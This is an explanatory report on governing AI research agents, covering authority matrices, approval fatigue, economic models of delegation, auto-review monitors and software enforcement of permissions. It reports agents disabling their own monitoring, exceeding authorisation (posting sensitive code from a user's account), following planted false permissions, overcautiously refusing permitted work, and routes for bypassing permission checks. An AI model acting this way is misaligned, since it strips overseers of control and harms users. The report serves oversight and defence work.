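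The last row includes agent monitoring because lists of research decisions tend to omit it. Pistillo and colleagues note that a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI covers which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of compute, but not whether to relax monitoring. They also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. No agent in the invented group may do this, and the research lead may do it only with the security lead's agreement, because the research lead might want faster results.

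The research lead is accountable in eight of the 12 rows, which looks wrong by Smith and Erwin's standards. Most of those decisions are rare, such as choosing a question or releasing a paper. Changes to shared code are frequent, but the lead is accountable for delegating their approval to a reviewing agent and doesn't read each one. If the lead fell behind, accountability for deletions would be the easiest to hand over, since a researcher already approves them.

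### One project, from question to paper

Suppose one of the researchers uses six agents to study whether a small model can summarise medical reports without losing negations, for example by changing "no fracture" to "fracture". During the project, the agents start 120 runs without asking permission, and people answer eight requests.

The first two requests go to the research lead, who approves the question and then the measure of success. An agent suggests scoring each summary by the number of words it shares with a doctor's summary. The researcher rejects this because a missing "no" would barely lower the score, and proposes counting the findings that each summary states correctly.

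The agents can now train models on public reports, edit code in their sandboxes and drop failed ideas without asking. The 120 runs average 20 GPU-hours each and use 2,400 in total, well within the 9,000 that six agents may use in a month. The best method then needs a test on confidential hospital reports. The security lead lets one agent read them until the test is over, and the researcher approves a training run of 300 GPU-hours.

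Two rows conflict when an agent discovers that a shared script cuts off every report after the first page. A reviewing agent can approve the repair as a change to shared code. But the script also prepares the reports on which the group tests its models, so the repair changes the measure of success, which requires the research lead's approval. The security template gives an action that falls into several classes the lowest level of autonomy among them. Applied to rows, this rule means the agent needs both approvals. The reviewing agent can check that the new code works, but it can't judge whether the scores still measure what the lead agreed to. The lead approves the repair on condition that the agents score all 120 models again, because the old and new scores aren't comparable. At 15 minutes on one GPU per model, this takes 30 GPU-hours and needs no further permission.

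Later, an agent plans to offer the model trained on hospital reports to agents on other projects that need a tool to summarise documents. No row of the matrix covers this step, because nothing would leave the group, no shared file would change and no new run would start. For such cases, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. At the edge of the envelope the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must either pass the decision up or not act.

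An agent often can't be certain whether an action is inside. In the version of the envelope that allows for this, the agent may act only if:

probability that the action meets all the conditions ≥ threshold for an action of that severity

The conditions concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The confidence an agent needs to act without asking never falls as the possible harm grows. Suppose the group sets this threshold at 80% for edits in a sandbox and 99% for anything involving patient data. An agent that is 90% sure may then make the edit but must ask before doing anything that involves patient data. Because the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of its confidence, an overconfident agent will ask too seldom. People in the group should therefore decide which kinds of action count as severe, rather than rely on the agent to recognise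 them.

Here the agent asks the researcher and carries on with other work. The researcher passes the question to the security lead, because a language model can reproduce passages from its training data and the other projects have no permission to read the hospital reports. The security lead refuses, and the agent offers a version trained only on public reports.

After the runs, a reviewing agent reads the logs and notices that the winning method's score is the best of 20 attempts that differed only in their random starting points. The researcher compares averages instead, and the method's advantage over the runner-up shrinks from six points to two. The researcher writes that this is too little to matter. A working agent replies that the gain is larger for long reports. The researcher checks this, revises the conclusion, and keeps both versions for the research lead.

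The last two answers concern publication. The research lead approves the release of the paper, the code and the trained model. The security lead agrees to everything except the model, which was trained on hospital reports, so the group releases only the paper and the code.

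## What an approval is worth when agents ask constantly

In the hospital-report project, people answered eight requests while the agents started 120 runs on their own. Agents with tighter limits ask far more often, so the approver has less time for each request. If the approver agrees to requests without reading them, the approval step doesn't block any of them.

### Auto-review at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where, by default, it may read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page. Users can also switch to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a third option, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A separate agent answers the requests in the user's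 place, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effects. OpenAI keeps the two agents apart because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

An illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use shows how few requests then reach a person:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
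| The reviewing agent approved the request | 713 |
| The reviewing agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewing agent refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. The ratios depend on the kind of work and on how much the sandbox allows.

The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026. Users had already approved these requests, so the figure shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions that users accept, but not that it stops dangerous ones. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a test, so OpenAI relied largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, for example by weakening security settings. It also refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from three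 kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. That figure falls to 90.2% when other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to refuse. On a harder benchmark, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers found cases where it approved commands it should have stopped. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot catch harm done inside. It is also unreliable against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI therefore recommends using other kinds of monitoring alongside it.

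Some Codex users grew tired of approval requests and switched to Full Access. A sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had written standing rules that let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so these users had in effect given Codex authority with no limit or expiry date.

### The load from 40 agents

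Suppose each of the invented group's 40 agents takes 500 actions a day, and that OpenAI's ratios apply:

40 agents × 500 actions × 7.2% = 1,440 requests a day

Reading 1,440 approval requests a day at two minutes each would take 48 hours, or eight hours for each of the six researchers, leaving them no time for research. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the reading would cost $7,200 a day.

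With a reviewing agent, about six requests a day would reach a person, or one per researcher. Each researcher could spend 20 minutes on that request, and the group would need only two hours a day in total. But the group would depend on the reviewing agent for the other 1,434 decisions, and the person accountable for those decisions would still have to answer for the agent's mistakes.

### Formal and real authority

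Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a principal can keep formal authority while a subordinate gains real authority.

In the model, the principal and the subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both parties can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

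If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because she expects it to be better than nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability:

(1 − E) × e

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The subordinate gets his way 81% of the time, although the principal could overrule him in every case. She makes the choice herself in 10% of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

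Whether this harms the principal depends on how far their interests agree. Her favourite project earns her B, and the subordinate's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. Likewise, the subordinate gets a private benefit b from his own favourite and βb from hers. Their costs of effort are g_P(E) and g_A(e). If the principal has formal authority, the payoffs are:

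Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and otherwise follows her suggestion if she has one:

Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

Subordinate: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Subtracting the principal's payoff under delegation from her payoff with formal authority shows what the right to decide is worth to her, if both parties' efforts stay the same:

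E × e × (1 − α) × B

This is also a reasonable measure of what an approval is worth. The right to overrule makes a difference only if both parties are informed and they want different things. Suppose B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5. An approver who is informed about 70% of requests gains 31.5 from having the final say. The gain falls to 4.5 if the approver is informed about only 10%, and to zero if the approver reads nothing, however important the decision.

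In Aghion and Tirole's model, adding subordinates reduces E because the burden of supervision depends on the total attention the principal pays to all of them. Suppose a researcher with one agent could be informed about 70% of its requests. Dividing the same attention among seven agents would reduce E from 0.7 to 0.1 for each. With e at 0.9, the share of decisions the agents effectively make would rise from 27% to 81% without any change to the authority matrix.

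In a version of the model where delay reduces profit, the principal also investigates for less time if the project will soon be obsolete. A researcher faces similar pressure to decide quickly when an agent has reserved processors that sit idle until someone approves the request.

### Where an AI agent breaks the model

Aghion and Tirole argue that when a principal is too busy to overrule her subordinates often, they put more effort into finding good projects. They conclude that a firm is always best off somewhat overloaded, with more subordinates than it would have if their effort did not depend on how closely she supervised them.

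Overloading the approver can make employees try harder, but it probably only reduces control over AI agents. How hard an agent searches depends on its underlying model, instructions and compute budget, and it has no career or private project at stake. The basic model of delegation fits agents better than employees in one respect, because it assumes a subordinate who doesn't respond to pay.

The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A language-model agent may instead confidently recommend something without any basis. In the example above, neither party was informed in 9% of cases, and nothing happened. With an AI agent, some of these cases could lead to a mistake being approved.

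Accepting a recommendation blindly makes sense only if the subordinate's preferred project is good for the principal on average. That may not be true of a request to delete shared data, where one bad approval can do more harm than many good ones do good. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one of the projects would cause a loss. An uninformed principal can then refuse every proposal until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that it is not the harmful one. The invented group could do this for deletions by having software attach a list of the affected files and the experiments that use them. The researcher would refuse any request without the list, even with no time to study the agent's reasons.

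Finally, α is fixed in the model, but for an AI agent nobody knows it exactly, and it can differ between tasks and change with a new AI model. An agent that shares the researcher's aims when cleaning data may still prefer a misleadingly high score when choosing which results to present.

### Better AI, less human effort

The more reliable an agent is, the less its approver gains from reading its requests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, where B is the payoff from the principal's preferred project and αe is the chance of getting that payoff by relying on the agent. If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain falls from half of B to a tenth. Approving without reading can therefore be a sensible use of time, at least until the agent does something that its average reliability doesn't reflect.

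Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organisation that employs a person and an AI system. The AI works on the principal's behalf and finds the principal's preferred project with probability E, at no cost beyond its development. The person can also look for projects, which takes effort, and the principal decides which of the two has the final say.

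The person works until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. That benefit is (1 − E)b if the AI has the final say and (1 − Eβ)b if the person does. Since β is at most 1, the person works at least as hard when they have the final say. In both cases they work less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

The drop in effort can outweigh the benefit of the AI. In one of their examples, b is 1 and effort costs e²/2, so a person working under the AI's authority chooses e = 1 − E. The principal's payoff is then EB + (1 − E)²αB. With B at 100 and α at 0.8, it comes to:

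| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Human effort (e) | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 70 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 80 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 90.8 |

In this example, an AI that succeeds half the time leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI. Giving the person the final say doesn't solve the problem, because the principal would still want an AI only if E were at least 0.8.

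Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI an organisation might want. A "replacement" AI has the final say, while an "augmentation" AI leaves it to a person, and both should be as good as possible. An "unreliable" AI has the final say but is deliberately worse than it could be, so people keep working. An "antagonistic" AI makes recommendations that people dislike, which gives them a reason to find something better themselves.

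The model is purely theoretical, and its results depend on how strongly people react to better AI. It also describes a person who searches for projects, while a researcher in the invented group mostly judges what agents have found. But the researcher faces the same temptation, because there is less reason to check a request that a reviewing agent is known to have checked already. Two approvals may therefore provide little more protection than one.

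### How people answer agents' requests

According to KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026), 63% of organisations require a person to validate what agents produce, up from 22% in early 2025. The survey doesn't show how carefully people check. Coding agents provide better evidence because their software records every answer to an approval request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may have stronger opinions about it.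 Either way, they seem to have more real authority over plans than over individual permission requests.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The AI reviewer did equally well throughout.

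The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the AI reviewer alone. If ten of the invented group's 1,440 daily requests were dangerous, reviewers like these testers would let through eight or nine of them, and the AI reviewer would let through about one.

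The comparison probably overstates how well the AI does against people, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The study tested people clicking through requests, and a person who spends 20 minutes on one decision may do much better.

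People outside the software industry also often approve agent actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones, or 40%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

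Another 35 participants first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions, or 67%. Their rules and decisions together blocked less than other participants did by deciding on every action.

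The difference in approval rates is hard to interpret, because the people who wrote rules saw only the requests their rules passed on. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But when the agent asked 23 people for permission to read private messages, 17 agreed. Participants felt about equally in control under all the arrangements Yan tested, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that the approvals work.

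These results matter for the invented group's matrix, where the limit in seven of the 12 rows is "Ask every time". That limit postpones the decision until the agent asks, and it protects the group only if someone reads the request.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request told the user too little, typically because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but reading it doesn't show the user what the script contains, and approving it permits all of it. The paper concludes that large numbers of uninformative requests push users towards allowing everything.

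For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, the time they had and the action's possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also recommend letting users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For instance, a researcher who refuses a 300-hour training run should be able to tell the agent whether a 100-hour version would be acceptable.

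### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but don't stop supervising. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted Claude more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

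Aghion and Tirole describe this arrangement as "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts without permission. The principal can stop the work later at some loss to herself, and does so only if she would lose more by letting it continue. For an agent, this suits training runs and reversible edits. It doesn't suit sending confidential data to a collaborator, because an interruption would come too late. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a group could reserve prior approval for a small part of the work.

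Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stops more often than people interrupt it. But Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments, and the interruption figures don't show whether people stepped in before anything went wrong.

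### Making requests worth reading

IMDA recommends asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. People should see a short request that makes the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score, instead of long logs. If they are asked to approve a plan, they should be able to edit it. For high-risk actions, they can be asked to write down a reason before they approve or reject.

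IMDA gives the example of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which explains complicated commands in plain language and mentions any side effects. Permission to edit files lasts only for the current session. If a command looks suspicious, the user has to approve it even if an earlier permission would cover it.

Someone also has to be available to answer requests. IMDA advises refusing actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. In the invented group, an agent that asks to delete a dataset at three in the morning would have to wait.

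### Testing whether approvals are real

A group can look for signs of rubber-stamping in its records. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, which is close to the override rate that IMDA recommends tracking. They add that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because subordinates don't propose what they expect a superior to reject. An agent that remembers earlier refusals could also hold back such proposals, and the override rate would then fall because the approver had been effective.

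The number of bad requests matters as well. Suppose a researcher in the invented group receives 240 requests a day, without help from a reviewing agent, and should refuse 1% of them. A careful reader would refuse two or three a day, while someone who approved everything unread would refuse none. But someone who refused two or three at random would have the same override rate as the careful reader, so the group should also have a second person reread a sample of the decisions.

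Very short response times are easier to interpret than long ones. If the researcher answered all 240 requests in half an hour, they spent an average of seven and a half seconds on each, which is too little to read a change to shared code. A slow answer could mean that the researcher read the change carefully or that they were away from their desk.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. With only six researchers, a difference may just mean that one person's agents make safer requests. Giving the same 20 requests to two researchers would make the comparison fairer. But if all six approve everything, nobody will stand out.

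Planted errors are the most direct test. The group inserts a request that the approver ought to refuse, makes sure that approving it has no effect, and records the decision. The share of these requests that an approver catches is a rough estimate of E. The errors should resemble the mistakes the group fears, such as a training run that includes the test data or an edit that quietly changes how a script calculates scores. Catching an obvious error, such as a command that erases a disk, would show only that the approver was paying minimal attention.

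Measuring one researcher's miss rate takes a long time. If the reviewing agent forwards six requests a day, each researcher sees about 30 a month, and the group could reasonably add two planted errors to those. After ten months each researcher would have seen 20 planted errors. Even one who caught them all might miss up to 14% of such errors, because someone with that miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Pooling the results gives the group 12 tests a month, enough to notice a serious problem within a few months. The reviewing agent can answer hundreds of planted requests in an afternoon, and the group should repeat that test whenever the agent's model changes.

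The researchers should know that planted errors exist, but not when they will come. This gives them a reason to keep reading even if the agents rarely make mistakes. Athey and colleagues' "unreliable" AI gives people the same reason, but by making real errors. If the researchers still miss many planted errors, the group should first cut the number of requests or improve the information in them. Reprimanding a tired approver is unlikely to help much, since people in Anthropic's test who had already answered 50 requests caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as people early in a session.

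## Turning the matrix into permissions that software enforces

A careful approver can't stop an action that an agent is able to take without asking. The invented group's matrix requires a researcher's approval for a training run of 300 GPU-hours, but the scheduling software will start the run without it unless someone has configured the software to check for that approval.

Many permission systems control only access, meaning which data a person or program may see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) contrasts this with "action control", which governs what an agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The matrix has rows for both access and actions, so the group needs both kinds of control.

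### From a row to a rule

The group first gives each agent its own identity. Ibrahim and Li require this so that agents never impersonate users. If an agent logs in as a researcher, the software gives it the researcher's wider permissions. Amazon employees said this happened with Kiro.

The identity should also show which model the agent runs on, because several of the group's grants end when the model changes. Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in cloud systems, identifies the machine or container but not the model, so they add a code computed from the model itself. A group that rents its model from another company can't compute this code and has to rely on the version number the company reports.

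Next, somebody translates the grant into a policy that software can read. The policy can be short. In the banking example in *AGENTCAP* (2026), the grant for sending money names the action, the account and the acceptable purposes, requires the agent to look up the balance first, and expires after 30 seconds.

The fourth row of the invented group's matrix lets a working agent start training runs. For one agent, it could become this policy:

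```
GRANT     row 4, "Start a run of up to 500 GPU-hours", matrix version 1
giver     researcher-3
holder    agent-17
expires   end of 31 March

WHEN agent-17 asks to start a run of h GPU-hours on dataset d:

  IF h is not a positive number, or h > 500          -> REFUSE
  IF agent-17 has no grant to read d                 -> REFUSE

  IN ONE STEP:
    IF the grant has expired
    OR h > 50
    OR agent-17's hours this month + h > 1,500
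    OR all agents' hours today + h > 1,700           -> ASK researcher-3
    OTHERWISE reserve h hours                        -> ALLOW

  IF researcher-3 approves this run, IN ONE STEP:
    IF approved hours this month + h > 9,000         -> REFUSE
    OTHERWISE reserve h hours                        -> ALLOW, once

  IN EVERY CASE:
    LOG time, agent, model, h, d, decision, approver, row 4, version 1
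```

The totals include hours that the software has reserved for current runs. A 20-hour run normally starts at once, but if the agents have already used 1,690 GPU-hours that day, the run would bring the total to 1,710, so the software asks the researcher. A 300-hour run always goes to the researcher. The software refuses a 600-hour run because it belongs to the next row, where only a researcher may start it. The software checks for refusals first so that researchers don't review requests they can't approve. A helper agent would need its own grant, with hours taken from agent-17's share.

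A credential an agent carries cannot enforce the monthly and daily totals. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents' identities and delegations, lets each credential state a spending ceiling, but the program that verifies the credential doesn't add up past spending, so the group still needs its shared running totals.

The researcher's approval covers one run and does not change the grant. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent with a $5,000 payment limit. When the agent proposes a much larger payment, two people must approve a digest, a short code computed from the exact transaction. The system then checks the policy again before it pays, and the $5,000 limit still applies to the agent's next proposal. Tying approval to the exact action also stops an agent from getting approval to train on one dataset and then training on another.

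### Checking each tool call

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function, such as "start training run". *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a program that intercepts every call before it takes effect. The program checks that the agent's credential is active and covers that kind of action. It then looks up the policy for that kind of action and refuses the call if there is none. Next, it compares the call's details with each rule. If the call breaks a rule, the program refuses it and gives the reason. Otherwise, it allows the call, or sends it to a person if the credential requires approval. The first published version did not yet include this approval step.

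If the checking program is down, the agent gets a refusal. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds in 1,000 measurements, so an agent that takes 500 actions a day would wait about 27 seconds a day.

The program works outside the model, so an attacker who persuades the model to make a forbidden call still has to get past the check. Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, offered a $5,000 bounty for tricking an agent. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. These results don't show how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would have blocked.

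The check works only if every action passes through it. An agent allowed to run its own programs could write one that contacts the scheduler directly, bypassing the check. Uchibeke cites a warning from the chipmaker NVIDIA that an application can no longer monitor what happens once it hands control to another program. The group's scheduler should therefore reject any job that arrives without an authorisation from the checking program.

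Each decision then goes into a log, which Uchibeke's program signs so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Goujon likewise requires every autonomous action to carry a verified authorisation. The group's log also records which row and version of the matrix applied. If a run was a mistake, the research lead can see whether the agent broke a rule, the policy encoded the row incorrectly, or the row granted too much authority.

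### Which rows software can enforce

Software can enforce a row only as far as the decision leaves a trace that a program can check. The rows of the invented group's matrix differ widely in this respect:

| Row | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run; start a larger run | Hours, totals, expiry and approval | Whether the run is worth its cost |
| Read confidential data | Which agent opens which files, and for which open task | Whether the agent uses the data only for that task |
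| Delete shared data | Whether a researcher approved deleting these files | Whether the researcher read the request |
| Change shared code or data; change this table or the monitoring | Whether the approvers agreed to this exact edit | Whether the edit has effects that nobody noticed |
| Send or release anything | The recipient, the files and the approvals | Whether a permitted message reveals a secret in other words |
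| Fix or change the measure of success | Edits to the scoring program | Whether an agent selects results by some other score |
| Design runs, edit sandbox code, drop ideas | Attempts to write outside the sandbox | Whether the work still serves the agreed question |
| Check how agents got their results | That the checker can read the logs but not change them | Whether the check was thorough |
| Choose a question; interpret results | Almost nothing | Whether an agent has made the decision itself |

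Limits on spending, access and deletion are the easiest to enforce because each of these actions needs a call to a system that the group controls. Limits on changing the research question are harder to enforce because no tool call corresponds to choosing one. An agent could gradually replace the question about negations in medical reports with an easier one about report length, using only runs it is allowed to start.

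The group can make such a row partly enforceable by requiring something that software can check. For example, each request for a run could include the number of an approved question and a sentence on how the run would help answer it. The scheduler can check that the question exists and that the project is still open. It can't check whether the sentence is true, so a researcher would have to read a sample of the requests. Without these checks, the row depends on the agent reading and following the rule.

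### How well models follow written limits

Language models from early 2025 often failed when several permissions applied to one request, even if they could apply each one separately. Three benchmarks from late 2026 tested newer models as agents with tools.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests at a fictional consulting firm. The two requests in a pair were identical except for one fact about authority, such as whether the user had permission to see a client's files. The model had to carry out one request and refuse the other, so a model that always acted or always refused scored zero. The models dated from early 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

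| What the model or software had | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests completed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Written permissions and the verified source of each text | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus a perfect check outside the model | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Written permissions greatly reduced forbidden actions but hardly affected how often the models completed permitted requests. Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on permitted requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, without mentioning any rule. In the invented group, an agent with valid permission to read hospital reports might refuse for the same reason. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which stopped each attempt after five turns. Excluding attempts that reached this limit, the models completed 67% of permitted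 requests.

Results also varied widely between models. With written permissions and sources, Gemini 3.1 Pro got both requests right in 64% of pairs. Grok 4.20 did so in 17%, because it refused only about a third of forbidden requests.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within limits set by ordinary instructions instead of a permission list. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases in which agents overstepped. Four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, attempted every task in several configurations. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the configuration. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

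The agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the subject area. This supports giving agents a quick way to ask the user, though it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to see.

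*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates, but its benchmark made overstepping especially tempting. In one example, an agent writing a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Across 648 tasks, the models that completed at least 90% of their work, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models, overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs.

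Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overstepped, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The agents also had to infer many limits from professional norms. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most of these tasks didn't require overstepping. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of its tasks, so a low violation rate can mean that an agent did little.

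Benchmark results conflict on whether more capable agents overstep their authority more. Cao and colleagues found that they do, in a comparison that included several weak models. Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and staying within authority. A group should therefore test its own agents on the rows of its own matrix, including requests the agents should carry out.

### An instruction is not a grant

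Agents have also overstepped in real work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody had authorised.

An instruction gives an agent a goal, and a grant specifies what the agent may do to reach it. People often leave the grant unstated because a colleague would know what is allowed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult a forum, which the user has allowed it to read but not to post on. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

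The invented group could prevent some of these misunderstandings by putting a sentence above its matrix: "No instruction to complete a task adds to the permissions below." Researchers can also state the limits in their requests. An agent may read "Get the evaluation working again" as permission to change whatever is blocking it. A better request is "Find out why the evaluation fails, repair it inside your sandbox, and ask before changing anything shared."

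The checking program should apply the same principle. It should let an agent start a 300-hour run only if there is a grant or an approval for that run. If the agent explains that a researcher told it to finish by Friday, that should not affect the decision.

### What each kind of rule costs

Text in the prompt is easy to write and can cover any row of the matrix, including the choice of a question. In Siu and colleagues' test, the explanations of sources and permissions took up about 305 tokens, not counting a line that listed the permissions themselves. If the group's 40 agents reread those 305 tokens before each of their 20,000 daily actions, they would process 6.1 million tokens a day, which would cost about €110 at €18 per million.

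The larger problem is that models make mistakes. Even with written permissions, they carried out 14% of the forbidden requests. Text in a prompt can also be imitated. When Siu and colleagues planted false permissions or sources in documents, the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs, although six of the ten models never did.

Enforcement outside the model avoids these errors wherever a program can make the check. Uchibeke reports that PCAS, another such system, raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. The main drawback is the staff time needed to write, test and update a policy for every tool. Uchibeke's system comes with 21 policies for payments, files, code, messages and other common actions, but none for computing time, so the group would have to write that one itself.

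Such rules are also rigid. The scheduler would stop a 51-hour run even if the extra hour would save a week's work, and the researcher would then have to deal with the request. A program can only block or allow the calls an agent makes, so it can't make an overcautious agent carry out permitted work. This is why even a perfect check left Siu and colleagues' models at 63%.

Some forbidden actions are hard to detect from outside the agent. Suppose an agent is allowed to email a colleague, and a document from a stranger tells it to do so. The email itself looks permitted, so the program enforcing the permissions would need to know which text prompted it. Siu and colleagues note that an access list can't provide this information, and their perfect check assumed the right answer.

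The group should enforce whatever it can outside the model and also show each agent its permissions. With the outside check in place, written permissions and sources raised the average share of completed requests only from 61% to 63%. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most cautious without them, they raised it from 32% to 60%. An agent that knows its limit can plan a 50-hour run from the start instead of discovering the limit when a request is refused.

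### When permissions and matrix disagree

A company could write a detailed matrix and then run its agents on software that has no way to enforce nearly all of it. Siu and colleagues examined the code of four related programs for running agents, including OpenClaw. The programs checked whether a message was allowed to reach the agent, and some reserved certain tools for the owner. None gave the model any information about what the user was allowed to do, and Siu and colleagues found no check that compared an agent's action with the user's permissions.

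Other differences between the matrix and the software's permissions develop later. Somebody widens an agent's access to fix an urgent problem and forgets to undo the change. The group lowers a limit in the matrix but not in the scheduler. A new tool has permissive default settings, or a user writes a standing exception, as some Codex users did for Python programs.

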